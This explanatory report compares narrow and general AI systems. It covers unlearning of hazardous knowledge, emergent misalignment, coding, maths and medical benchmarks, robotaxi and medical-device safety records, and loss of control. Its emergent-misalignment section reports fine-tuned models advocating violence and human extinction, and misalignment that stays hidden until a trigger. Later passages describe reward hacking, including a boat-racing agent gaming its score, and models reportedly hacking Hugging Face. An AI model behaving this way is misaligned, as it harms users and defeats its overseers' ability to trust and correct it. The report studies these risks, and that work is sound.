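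Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on Wikipedia so that its knowledge of biology could be removed. They reserved a few units in each layer, let articles labelled as biology adjust only those units, and deleted the units after training. What the model learned from unlabelled biology passages mostly ended up in the reserved units too, because those units had already started to specialise. The method slowed the learning of general knowledge by about 5 or 6%, and undoing its effects took seven times as much further training as undoing those of a standard unlearning method.

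Roland and colleagues built models with four removable modules, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. The operator can switch on any combination, so a single training run provides many versions. Each version came close to matching a model that had never seen the excluded subjects. When half the labels were missing, the modules excluded unwanted knowledge much better than filtering did.

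Both methods require a developer to retrain from scratch. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) instead modified finished mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small sub-networks, or "experts". They added new experts, trained the model further to move hazardous knowledge into them, and then removed them. In a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model, this lowered the score on a hazardous biology test by 48.4 percentage points and changed the score on a general knowledge test by less than three. They then put the extra experts back, gave the whole model a long course of ordinary training, and removed the experts again. The reduced model's hazardous biology score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, while the score of a model treated with the best rival method rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, nearly matching the original model.

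These methods remove some abilities from a general model rather than produce a narrow one. A language model without virology can still do nearly everything else. To get a model that could only do structural engineering, a developer would have to remove almost everything else, whereas the heaviest filter Rathi and Radford tried removed half of the text. At some point the developer would also start removing the prerequisites of structural engineering. Roland and colleagues warn that perhaps no method can separate abilities that overlap heavily.

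Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for removing tendencies. O'Brien and colleagues note that other researchers had little success making models better behaved by filtering out toxic language. They suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small set of documents, while a tendency to be rude or to go along with harmful requests can arise from almost any text. Similarly, *No Safe Dose* (2026) reports that image generators trained without a single image labelled unsafe still produced some unsafe ones, and that fine-tuning them on only safe images made the problem worse.

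### Narrow training that changes behaviour broadly

Fine-tuning a model on one subject can unexpectedly change how it behaves on unrelated ones. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered this in 2025 when they fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on computer code with security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with programming, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. It suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

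Betley's group also ran a control, described in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), in which they presented the same flawed code as material for a computer security course. Most of the broad effect disappeared. Since the code had hardly changed, the model was evidently responding to what the examples implied about their author's intentions.

Other groups have since produced emergent misalignment with wrong advice in many fields, and even with data that looks innocent, such as lists of unusual aesthetic preferences. They disagree about the cause. One theory is that a general model has already learned to imitate many kinds of character, and that bad examples strengthen a malicious one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers good evidence for this. It identifies a pattern of internal activity that existed before any fine-tuning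 and was used in fine-tuning on all four of the unrelated kinds of bad data tested. Blocking the pattern during fine-tuning cut the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding it to a model with no fine-tuning raised the rate as high as 45.4%.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects to explanations that treat models like people and looks instead at how the training data relates to what the model has already learned. More relevant here, it cites a finding that it is easier to make a model misbehave broadly than on one task alone. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule to look for a model that had learned the narrow lesson equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong example. Both findings suggest that a narrow lesson is not the simplest thing for a general model to learn from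 narrow data.

The effect's existence is more certain than its size. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that the size depends heavily on minor features of the training data. A handful of good examples appeared to cure a misaligned model almost immediately, mostly because the answers differed in length. With lengths equalised, models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour.

Domingues and colleagues tried to measure emergent misalignment more carefully, using eight models, 13 training datasets and more than 3,000 test items. They excluded questions on the subject of the fine-tuning, so they didn't count bad medical answers against a model trained to give them. For nearly every model, they also trained a counterpart on the same questions with good answers. These counterparts showed almost no misalignment, which means that fine-tuning on a narrow subject is not harmful in itself.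 They also found that two models with the same overall rate of misalignment could misbehave in different ways, for example by deceiving people more or discriminating more. They trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

The twins' near-perfect record suggests that a team fine-tuning a general model on sound engineering data for a bounded mission has little reason to expect it to turn malicious. The mission's metric is more likely to cause trouble, because reward hacking on harmless tasks can also cause emergent misalignment. A model that learns to cheat on a test of grid management may therefore start to behave worse in conversations unrelated to electricity. According to Domingues and colleagues, the available remedies reduce the effect without eliminating it, and some only hide it until a particular context brings it out. A system that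 never had general abilities, such as a protein model, avoids this problem because it doesn't hold conversations.

### The kinds of narrowness on offer

Developers can build a system that is both strong and narrow when the domain has plenty of its own data and its skills don't depend on broad knowledge of the world, as with protein structure and board games. They can also build a general model that lacks knowledge of selected subjects, with a small loss in its other abilities, and the gap lasts much longer if they create it during training. This helps against particular dangers, but the model is still general-purpose. Fine-tuning alone produces neither kind of system, and it can also change the model's character.

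None of these experiments reduced a model that was excellent at programming or mathematics to that skill alone. Michaud and colleagues think the prospects for doing so depend on what general ability consists of. If a large model is mostly a collection of separate skills, developers should eventually be able to extract the ones they want. But if its strength comes from a single method of reasoning that it applies to everything, removing its generality would also remove that strength. The parity puzzle and the pruning experiments are too simple to show which is true. The answer matters most in software and research, where demand for capable AI is strongest.

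## Do specialised systems keep up with general ones?

Developers have little commercial reason to build specialised systems unless customers will choose them over general ones. The fairest test would compare systems released in the same month, with the same computing budget, on work that somebody would pay for. Published comparisons seldom meet these conditions, so a specialised system can look better than it is because its developer used more computing power on each answer, or worse because the general system is a year newer.

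Most of the specialised systems in these comparisons are general models with further training in one subject or extra software around them. Their results are good evidence on whether focusing on a domain helps, but weaker evidence on whether a company could manage without general models.

### Programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school students, has six problems worth 100 points each. Each problem has several subtasks, such as solving it only for small inputs, and contestants can submit up to 50 programs per problem.

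*Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (El-Kishky, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI entered a system called o1-ioi in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. OpenAI started from o1, a general model that reasons at length before it answers, trained it further on hard programming problems, and designed a contest strategy by hand. For each subtask, o1-ioi generated 10,000 programs and a set of test inputs. The strategy was to group the programs that gave identical outputs, rank the groups, and submit the best candidates, starting with the hardest subtask.

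o1-ioi scored 213 points, about the middle of the human field. Submitting 50 of its programs at random would have earned 156 on average, so the strategy was worth nearly 60 points. A gold medal took about 360, which o1-ioi could only reach with 10,000 submissions per problem.

The researchers later gave the same problems to o3, OpenAI's next general model. It wrote about 1,000 programs per problem, and they simply submitted the 50 that had taken the most computation. It scored 396, enough for a gold medal. During training, o3 had learned to check its work by writing a slow, simple program that was easy to get right, then comparing the outputs with those of its faster program.

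Ratings on CodeForces, a website for competitive programmers, separate the steps more clearly:

| System | CodeForces rating |
|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 |
| o1-ioi (o1 with further training on code) | 1807 |
| o1-ioi, rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 |
| o1-ioi with the full hand-built strategy | 2214 |
| o3, with no hand-built strategy | 2724 |

Specialising o1 clearly helped while the underlying model stayed the same, raising its rating by 541 points. Moving to o3 added another 510 points. OpenAI published the o3 results within half a year of the contest, which shows how briefly a specialised system can stay ahead. The gain doesn't show that o3 used computing power more efficiently, because OpenAI used far more of it to train o3. o3 was also much better than o1 at fixing faults in real software, where there are often no public tests for a contest strategy to use.

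Specialised systems have done well at the contest since then. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group at the chip maker NVIDIA took a general model that anyone can download, added a method of grouping and ranking programs, and reached the gold standard on the 2025 problems. The group then built a system for the 2026 contest. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (Ficek, Narenthiran and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 535.4 points, while the best student scored 498.27. The group ran it during the contest, under the students' time limits, on up to 760 of the company's chips.

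To build it, they collected 22,000 past problems and had other general models write out worked solutions. They then trained two of NVIDIA's own general models on these solutions. Nano uses 3 billion of its parameters for each token, and Ultra uses 55 billion. The results of a single try at the 2025 problems show how much the training helped:

| Model | Share of IOI 2025 points |
|---|---|
| Nano, general | 21.7% |
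| Nano, specialised | 48.5% |
| Ultra, general | 45.5% |
| Ultra, specialised with DeepSeek-V4-Flash's solutions | 50.7% |
| Ultra, specialised with GLM-5.2's solutions | 59.4% |
| GLM-5.2, general | 66.0% |

In the best result here for small specialised models, the specialised Nano beat the general Ultra, which uses about 18 times as many parameters per token. But Ultra gained much less from specialising than Nano did, which suggests specialisation helps less as the underlying model gets stronger. Ultra's training on the worked solutions was also shorter, so the comparison of their gains isn't exact. Even the best specialised model did worse on a single try than GLM-5.2, the general model that had taught it.

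The contest system made up for this with many tries. In each of the first four rounds, it wrote 200 programs per problem, submitted 10 different ones, and used their scores to guide the next round. In the last round it wrote 1,000 per problem. Ficek and colleagues compressed the model to make it run 3.7 times as fast, although this lowered its single-try performance by 6.6 percentage points. They did not enter GLM-5.2 in the contest with the same strategy and chips, so nobody knows whether the specialised model would have beaten its teacher on equal terms.

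### Mathematics

In 2024, two specialised systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, attempted the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. They solved four of the six problems, enough for a silver medal, but needed two to three days of computation, while students get 4.5 hours per session, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. A year later, Google and OpenAI each solved five of that year's six problems with general-purpose reasoning models, according to The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025). These models kept to the students' time limit and used no outside tools. Until then, specialised models had done much better than general ones, according to Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Chatbots Claim Gold at International Math Olympiad*.

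According to a statement quoted in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, Google had trained its general model on theorem-proving data and given it a collection of good solutions and hints on how to approach olympiad problems. The general models publicly available at the time scored at most 13 points, below the 19 needed for a bronze medal. Specialised preparation may therefore have mattered a lot in 2025. But Google's model could still do other things, so the company didn't have to choose between mathematics and the rest of the market.

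In 2026, Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu both reported that their AI systems had scored full marks in a top maths contest, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей* (2026) adds that an investor gave the problems to systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot and Axiom Math, and that all four scored 42 out of 42. Axiom Math is a start-up that concentrates on mathematics, so a specialist kept up with the general developers, but the contest can no longer show which of them is ahead because they all got full marks.

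Open problems are a harder test. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart if someone places n points on a plane. He conjectured that the largest possible number grows only barely faster than n. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved this by constructing arrangements, for infinitely many values of n, with at least

n^(1+δ)

such pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin has since shown that δ can be 0.014. According to OpenAI (2026), the proof came from a general-purpose model that it had neither trained specifically for mathematics nor set up to search for proofs.

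The model's main ideas came from algebraic number theory, which studies extensions of the ordinary whole numbers. Experts were surprised that it applied to a problem about points on a plane. Finding the connection required knowledge beyond geometry but perhaps not beyond mathematics, so the proof is better evidence for the value of breadth within mathematics than for the value of knowing other subjects.

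The Fields medallists' declaration came just after a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can break down in finite time. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI found the proof with 10,000 agents running on an advanced model it had not released. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude, the company's general-purpose model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns a function that helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur.

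Although general models now lead in finding proofs, specialised programs still lead in checking them, and they played a large part here. Alpöge published the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The proof ran to 17 million lines, and independent mathematicians confirmed it the next day with several proof-checking programs (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). Proof checkers are about as narrow as software can be, and no human referee could have checked the proof that quickly.

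Williams also suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and coding. If so, part of the leading models' success would come from a strong specialism within a general product, but a bounded mathematics programme would still have to compete with that product.

### Medicine

General models now get near-perfect scores on the US medical licensing exam, but its multiple-choice questions reward memory. *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* (King and Nori, 2025) describes a harder benchmark that Microsoft built from 304 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. An AI system first gets a short description of the patient. It can then ask questions or order tests, each with a realistic price, until it commits to a diagnosis. The diagnosis counts as correct if it matches the one the journal published.

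Microsoft's own entry, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is software that makes a general language model behave like a panel of doctors, who propose diagnoses, choose the next test, consider its cost and check their reasoning. It contains no new medical model. With o3 as the underlying model, it got 85.5% of the cases right. It improved the results of every general model Microsoft tried, from six families. Its tests also cost less than those chosen by any of the models alone.

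Twenty-one experienced physicians averaged 20% on the cases they completed. They had to work without colleagues, textbooks or AI, and King and Nori acknowledge that the system still needs testing on everyday illnesses. The physicians' score also provides little evidence about specialised AI. It is more relevant to compare a general model alone with the same model using the orchestrator, and this specialised software did improve the results. Hand-built strategies similarly helped o1, but o3 did not need them. The orchestrator's advantage may also shrink as general models learn to plan tests for themselves.

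Microsoft lists no model trained only on medicine among those it tested, so the results don't show whether one would do better. King and Nori do offer a reason to expect a broad system to be better at diagnosis. Doctors have to choose between covering many conditions and knowing one area deeply, and no doctor covers everything in the journal's cases, but an AI system doesn't have to make that choice. A patient's fever could come from almost any organ, so a specialist in one of them would often look in the wrong place. Reading a chest X-ray is a narrower task, and Microsoft has a separate system for radiology called RAD-DINO.

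### Where specialised systems hold their own

AlphaFold is still the standard example of a specialised system that outperforms general ones. Goldfeder and colleagues credit its accuracy to a design and training process that DeepMind made for one problem, predicting protein structures. Weather forecasting is similar. DeepMind's GraphCast, from 2023, learned from about four decades of weather records and can produce a ten-day global forecast in under a minute on a single chip. A general assistant asked about next week's weather looks up someone else's forecast instead of calculating one from measurements of the atmosphere.

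Both systems learn from data that looks nothing like text. Most of what a language model learns about history or law doesn't help predict where an atom or a storm will go, so developers of general models start with little advantage. Both problems also have a clear score, because scientists can compare each prediction with a measurement. A small team can therefore improve its system without the broad judgment that general models are good at.

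Driving shares some of these features. A car's cameras and other sensors produce a constant stream of data, and the car has to react within a fraction of a second, even where it has no phone signal, so it can't rely on a huge model in a distant data centre. But driving is a weaker case for specialised systems than protein structure, because it requires broad knowledge. A model with broad training may be better at interpreting a police officer's hand signals or a mattress falling off a truck.

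A general model can do routine text work well, such as sorting invoices or labelling customer complaints, so a small specialised model has to be cheaper or faster to compete. The Nano result suggests that it sometimes is. Unlike AlphaFold's lead, this one lasts only as long as the general model is too slow or too expensive.

### The bitter lesson and a reply to it

The computer scientist Richard Sutton observed in his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson* that methods which improve with more computing power tend to outperform methods that depend on people's knowledge of the domain. The lesson is bitter because researchers like to build what they know into a system, and doing so often helps at first. DARPA's speech contests and o3's victory over o1-ioi both fit this pattern.

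Goldfeder and colleagues, who include the neural network pioneer Yann LeCun, accept Sutton's observation but reject the conclusion that everyone should build general systems. They distinguish knowing about a domain from focusing on it. As computers get more powerful, engineers will need to know less about proteins to build a system that predicts their shapes, but the system will still do better if they devote all its training to proteins.

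Goldfeder and colleagues give several reasons why specialised systems can do better than general ones. The "no free lunch" theorem in machine learning says that no single method is best for every possible problem, so a method has to suit its problem to outperform others. Computing power is also limited, and whatever a system uses to learn to fold laundry is not available for learning about proteins. Learning several tasks together can also make a model worse at each, because the tasks compete for the same weights. Even large general models use mixture-of-experts designs, which Goldfeder and colleagues see as evidence that specialising works.

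They propose replacing AGI as the field's goal with Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence, meaning AI that can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it learns something new. They don't regard people as general either. Their example is Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player ever but loses to programs that are not hard to write.

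NVIDIA's contest results support the distinction between knowledge and focus. Training Ultra on contest problems, a form of focus, raised its single-try score from 45.5% to 59.4%. The hand-designed changes to the last round, which are closer to domain knowledge, made no clear difference. The system scored 535.4 points with them in the contest and averaged 521.7 without them in five later runs, which ranged from 495 to 545.8, so the higher contest score could have been luck.

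The o3 result is harder to reconcile with their argument, because a newer general model improved results more than specialising had. The argument about limited computing power assumes that the specialist and the generalist have the same budget, but in a market they don't. Suppose a hundred industries could each pay $50 million for a model of their own. A company that sells one model to all of them can spend $5 billion on it. Each customer gets nearly the full benefit of that $5 billion if the industries mostly need the same things, such as careful reasoning and good code. If they need nothing in common, each gets about $50 million worth, the same as it would from its own model.

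The dispute depends mostly on how much different tasks have in common, and Goldfeder and colleagues agree that learning tasks together can help when they share an underlying structure. Mathematics, programming and diagnosis share a good deal because people do all of them largely by reasoning in words and symbols, while tasks involving proteins have very little in common with doing laundry. The "no free lunch" theorem can't settle the dispute because it covers every conceivable problem, including many random ones that nobody wants to solve.

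Goldfeder and colleagues also doubt that models which write one token after another can handle long tasks, because their mistakes pile up. If each token has a chance e of being wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens has no mistakes is

P = (1 − e)^n

GLM-5.2 wrote an average of about 86,000 tokens per attempt at an IOI 2025 problem. If it averaged one mistake per 10,000 tokens, only about one attempt in 5,400 would be free of mistakes, yet it earned two thirds of the points on single tries. Either it makes far fewer mistakes than that or, more plausibly, it corrects many of them, as o3 did by testing its own programs. The formula doesn't account for correction. The Riemann proof, which is 17 million lines long and passed every check, is even stronger evidence that long work is possible when mistakes can be detected and corrected.

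Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about focus, their proposal does not favour narrow systems. Their goal is an AI that could quickly learn any important task. Such an AI would be extremely adaptable, and Aguirre counts adaptability as part of generality. A developer could pursue this goal and still build the kind of system that critics of the race to AGI fear.

*NGENT* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) takes the opposite view, that the next generation of AI agents should combine abilities from many domains. Its best argument is that someone who wants to automate office work, get technical help and receive personal advice would rather use one system than three. The paper offers little evidence that combining these abilities improves each one, and its own experiments only try to give a capable assistant a more engaging personality. Still, customers may choose a general product for its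 convenience even where a specialised one is slightly better.

### Cost per task

A specialised system costs money before it does any work, because someone has to collect the data and train it. Suppose this costs F. Each task then costs s with the specialised system and g with a general one. If s is lower than g, the specialised system becomes cheaper overall after n tasks, where

n = F / (g − s)

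For example, if the fixed cost F is $200,000 and each task costs 1 cent on the specialised system and 5 cents on the general model, the specialised system pays for itself after 5 million tasks. If the general model's price then falls to 2 cents, it takes 20 million tasks. A large bank could run that many fairly quickly, but most laboratories never would.

The comparison should also include the cost of mistakes. If a mistake costs $100 to fix, one extra mistake per thousand tasks adds an average of 10 cents per task, which is more than either system's price in this example. Customers whose mistakes are expensive should choose mostly on accuracy. In medicine, the cost of the tests a system orders can also matter more than the cost of computing, so the orchestrator's lower spending on tests is a real advantage.

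Cline's *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents* reports that a general model from the Chinese company DeepSeek achieved a gold-medal score on the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad problems for 12 cents. That price covers only the best of several attempts at each problem. A customer who didn't already know the answers would also have to pay for the other attempts and for someone to choose between them. Even so, a specialised system would struggle to earn back its training costs against a general model this cheap.

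At the other extreme, OpenAI spent "millions of dollars" on the Navier–Stokes proof, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents wrote about 130 billion tokens on that problem and 300 billion on all the problems they attempted. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens would cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's model at the time. At that rate, the Navier–Stokes tokens would cost $6.5 million. A specialised prover that needed a tenth of the tokens would have saved nearly $6 million, a strong financial reason to use one if it could find the proof at all.

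Extra computing may favour the stronger model, however. Over five rounds of NVIDIA's standard contest strategy, the specialised Nano gained 108 points on the 2025 problems and the specialised Ultra gained 158. Ultra was slightly behind after the first round but finished 34 points ahead. A small model that seems good value for a single attempt can therefore fall behind when the customer will pay for many.

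### When specialising costs a developer the market

A developer gives up little by specialising when a general model can't easily use the data, as with proteins and the atmosphere, or can't respond fast enough. The same is true when millions of people need a routine task done the same way for years. In these cases a bounded mission serves the developer's commercial interests, so a funder who wants narrow systems doesn't have to ask anyone for a sacrifice.

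Specialising sacrifices much more in software, research and most office work, because these jobs change from day to day and rely on reasoning that general models get from all their training. A specialised product may lead for a few months, but its maker has to recover its development costs before the next general model arrives. Starting again from that new model, as NVIDIA did, is probably the most reliable way to stay competitive.

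A developer who has given up general models altogether cannot build a specialised system the way NVIDIA built its contest system, which began as a general model and was trained on solutions from another. Without either model, NVIDIA would have started much further behind than any of the scores here indicate.

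## Which risks does narrowing remove, and which does it leave?

Advanced AI could do harm in four main ways. A system could do its job badly and hurt someone by accident. It could act in ways that its operators don't want and can't stop, which researchers call loss of control. A person could misuse it. And AI could concentrate power in a few companies or governments.

A narrow system should lower all four risks, though for different reasons, and the evidence is much better for some than for others. Most of the evidence compares narrow AI with people or older products, because few general systems have done the same dangerous jobs long enough for a direct comparison.

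### Testing against a specification

A specification is a written statement of what a product must do and under what conditions. A lift's maker, for example, states its maximum load, so an inspector can load it to that weight and check that the brakes hold. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, argue that developers should build AI to specifications too. They call a system general if outside users can ask it to do many different tasks. A developer who instead divides a large system into modules, each with one stated job, can test each module separately.

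The developer can also give each module only the access it needs, a principle known as least privilege. A program that reads X-rays needs the image and a processor, but not the internet or the hospital's payroll. If the program is faulty, or an attacker takes it over, the damage is limited to what the program can reach. Limited access isn't always enough, because other programs may act on a module's output without checking it. El-Mhamdi and colleagues mention a language model that only writes replies to emails. Attackers could use it to spread a worm if another program sends the replies automatically.

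In *The TESCREAL bundle*, Gebru and Torres (2024) make a similar argument about AGI. Much of their paper is about the ideologies they believe inspired the goal of building AGI, but they also argue that engineers can't properly test a system that has no defined purpose. They urge researchers to work on defined tasks for which people can develop safety protocols.

Some simple statistics support this. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is

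(1 − p)^n

This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So if a system completes 3,000 tests without a failure, its makers can be 95% confident that it fails less than once in a thousand cases. But this only works if the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will meet in use. A taxi company in Phoenix can get a reasonable sample by recording trips around Phoenix. The developer of a general assistant can sample last month's requests, but users keep making new kinds of requests, and attackers look for ones that the tests missed.

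El-Mhamdi and colleagues also think general models are easier to attack. Developers train these models on text from all over the web, and genuine documents vary so much that one planted to corrupt the model doesn't stand out. Models that accept very long inputs also give attackers more room to write prompts that get around their safeguards. But these weaknesses come from a model's size and data, so a large specialised model trained on web text would share them.

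Many tasks are hard to specify. El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act runs to 144 pages and is still far from precise enough for a computer to check. People also disagree about what some systems should do, such as those that moderate posts or recommend videos. For these, El-Mhamdi and colleagues suggest specifying who decides and how, much as a constitution sets out how a country makes its laws. Even a narrow neural network is difficult to verify completely. Nobody can write an exact definition of a picture that contains a pedestrian, so engineers can test a pedestrian detector but can't prove that it is always right.

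Their definition also depends on what users can ask for, so a huge language model that only offered translation would count as specialised. Many of the benefits they describe therefore come from limits on deployment. An operator can also put those limits on a general model, though users may get around them.

A general system might also make fewer mistakes. El-Mhamdi and colleagues discuss Stein's paradox, which says that when estimating three or more quantities, combining their data can give a lower total expected error than estimating each from its own data, even if the quantities are unrelated. They reply that combining data takes more computing power and lets one corrupted dataset affect every estimate. The total error can also fall while some of the estimates get worse, so a hospital that needs only one of them may not benefit.

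### The robotaxi record

Waymo has the best safety record for specialised AI in a dangerous job. Its robotaxis drive without human supervision, but only in certain places and conditions, which engineers call the operational design domain. No company has a car that can drive itself under all conditions.

The main peer-reviewed comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025) covers 56.7 million miles with nobody behind the wheel. It compares eleven types of crash against a human baseline built from police-reported crashes and state data on miles driven. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*, the study found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer pedestrian crashes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, according to *Where ADS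 Crashes Differ* (2026).

Insurance claims also support this, and they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo's cars had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than even new cars with modern driver-assistance features.

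The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which is independent of Waymo, published its own comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers in July 2026. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies had to report even trivial scrapes until the rules changed in 2025, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. IIHS researchers therefore read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They found 64 in about 50 million driverless miles, or roughly 1.3 per million miles. The rate for human drivers in the same places and years was about three times as high.

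Waymo also publishes a running total, which had reached 271.3 million miles by June 2026.

| Comparison | Driverless miles | Human baseline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes | 85% fewer suspected serious injuries |
| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | All insured drivers | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| IIHS | About 50 million | 222 billion miles in the same places and years | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer injury crashes |
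| Waymo's running total | 271.3 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for where Waymo drives | 95% fewer serious-injury crashes, 82% fewer injury crashes |

These four comparisons cover many of the same miles, so they are not independent. The size of the benefit also depends on the baseline. Waymo raises the human rate of injury crashes to allow for the 32% that people don't report. Without this adjustment, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.6 per million miles, and Waymo's reduction would still be 74%, compared with 82%.

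Results also vary by city. IIHS found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where Waymo had driven relatively little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) notes that Waymo stayed off freeways during the study period and that robotaxis often drive empty, which leaves fewer occupants to injure. Crash counts also miss some bad driving. Streetsblog USA's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) mentions robotaxis that passed school buses or blocked emergency vehicles.

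Waymo may not be typical of its industry. Other companies don't publish their driverless mileage, so IIHS could not calculate their crash rates. *Rise of the machines*, the paper behind the IIHS announcement, limits its results to the vehicles studied. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. In 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver hit her.

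A narrow job doesn't make a system safe either. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, in simulation and on a test track. The system had only 6 of the 14 driving skills on their list and crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times as often as the average human driver, though it is about as specialised as Waymo's system. But because its job was well defined, outsiders could list the skills it needed and find which were missing before anyone used it as a taxi.

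Waymo's robotaxis crash less often than human drivers, which is strong evidence that a specialised system with a defined operating range can be very safe. It is weak evidence that a general AI system would drive worse, because humans crash more often as a result of getting tired, drunk and distracted, not because they are general.

### The medical-device record

Specialised medical AI has a more mixed record. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared more than a thousand AI devices, most of them for radiology. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 devices that the FDA approved between 1995 and August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 (4.8%), half within about 15 months of approval.

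Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) used a slightly different list in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* and found that 60 of 950 devices had been recalled. Some were recalled more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Manufacturers attributed 109 of these to errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the usual share for devices cleared by the same route.

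AI devices don't seem to be recalled more often overall than other devices. *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices* gives a recall rate of 11.4% for a much larger group of devices that the FDA cleared over 16 years. This comparison favors AI devices because many of them are newer and have had less time to fail. Recalls are also a poor measure of harm, since the reason for one can range from a labelling error to a dangerous fault.

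The most likely explanation for the early recalls is a lack of testing. Most of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, which requires a manufacturer to show that its product is substantially equivalent to an existing one, but not to run a new trial on patients. According to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, almost no AI devices have evidence that patients do better with them.

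Ren and colleagues found that manufacturers recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. Some of this gap reflects other differences between the devices. In their model of a typical radiology device with no reported problems, the chance of a recall within a year was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, though the margins of error were wide. Lee and colleagues found a stronger link, in which devices without clinical validation had nearly three times the odds of a recall.

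A narrow purpose makes thorough testing possible, but a regulator still has to require it. Ren and colleagues found that the most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them. A busy clinic, for instance, may try a program on a child even though its specification says it is for adult chest scans. Developers of bounded systems therefore need to plan for unintended uses, though there are fewer of these than with a general assistant.

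### Loss of control and reward hacking

Narrowing should reduce loss of control more than any other risk. To escape from its operators, a system would need abilities such as writing software, planning and deceiving people, and a narrow system lacks most of them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that in July 2026 OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A protein-structure model could not have done this, however badly its developers had trained it.

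This argument strongly supports the claim that narrowing reduces risk, but we can't say by how much, because nobody knows how likely a general system is to cause a catastrophe. People can also lose control of narrow systems, though on a smaller scale. For example, an autonomous weapon with no general abilities could attack the wrong target after its operator loses radio contact.

An AI system built for a bounded mission can still reward hack, which means scoring well on a metric without doing what the metric was meant to measure. Aguirre points out that even when people can define a goal clearly, they can't reliably predict what an AI system will do to achieve it. A clear metric makes training easier, but it doesn't restrict the methods the system may find.

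Even very simple systems can pursue a goal in ways their designers didn't intend. In *Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (2016), Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, describe a program that learned to play a boat-racing game. It earned points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets as they reappeared. It outscored human players despite crashing into other boats, catching fire and never finishing the race.

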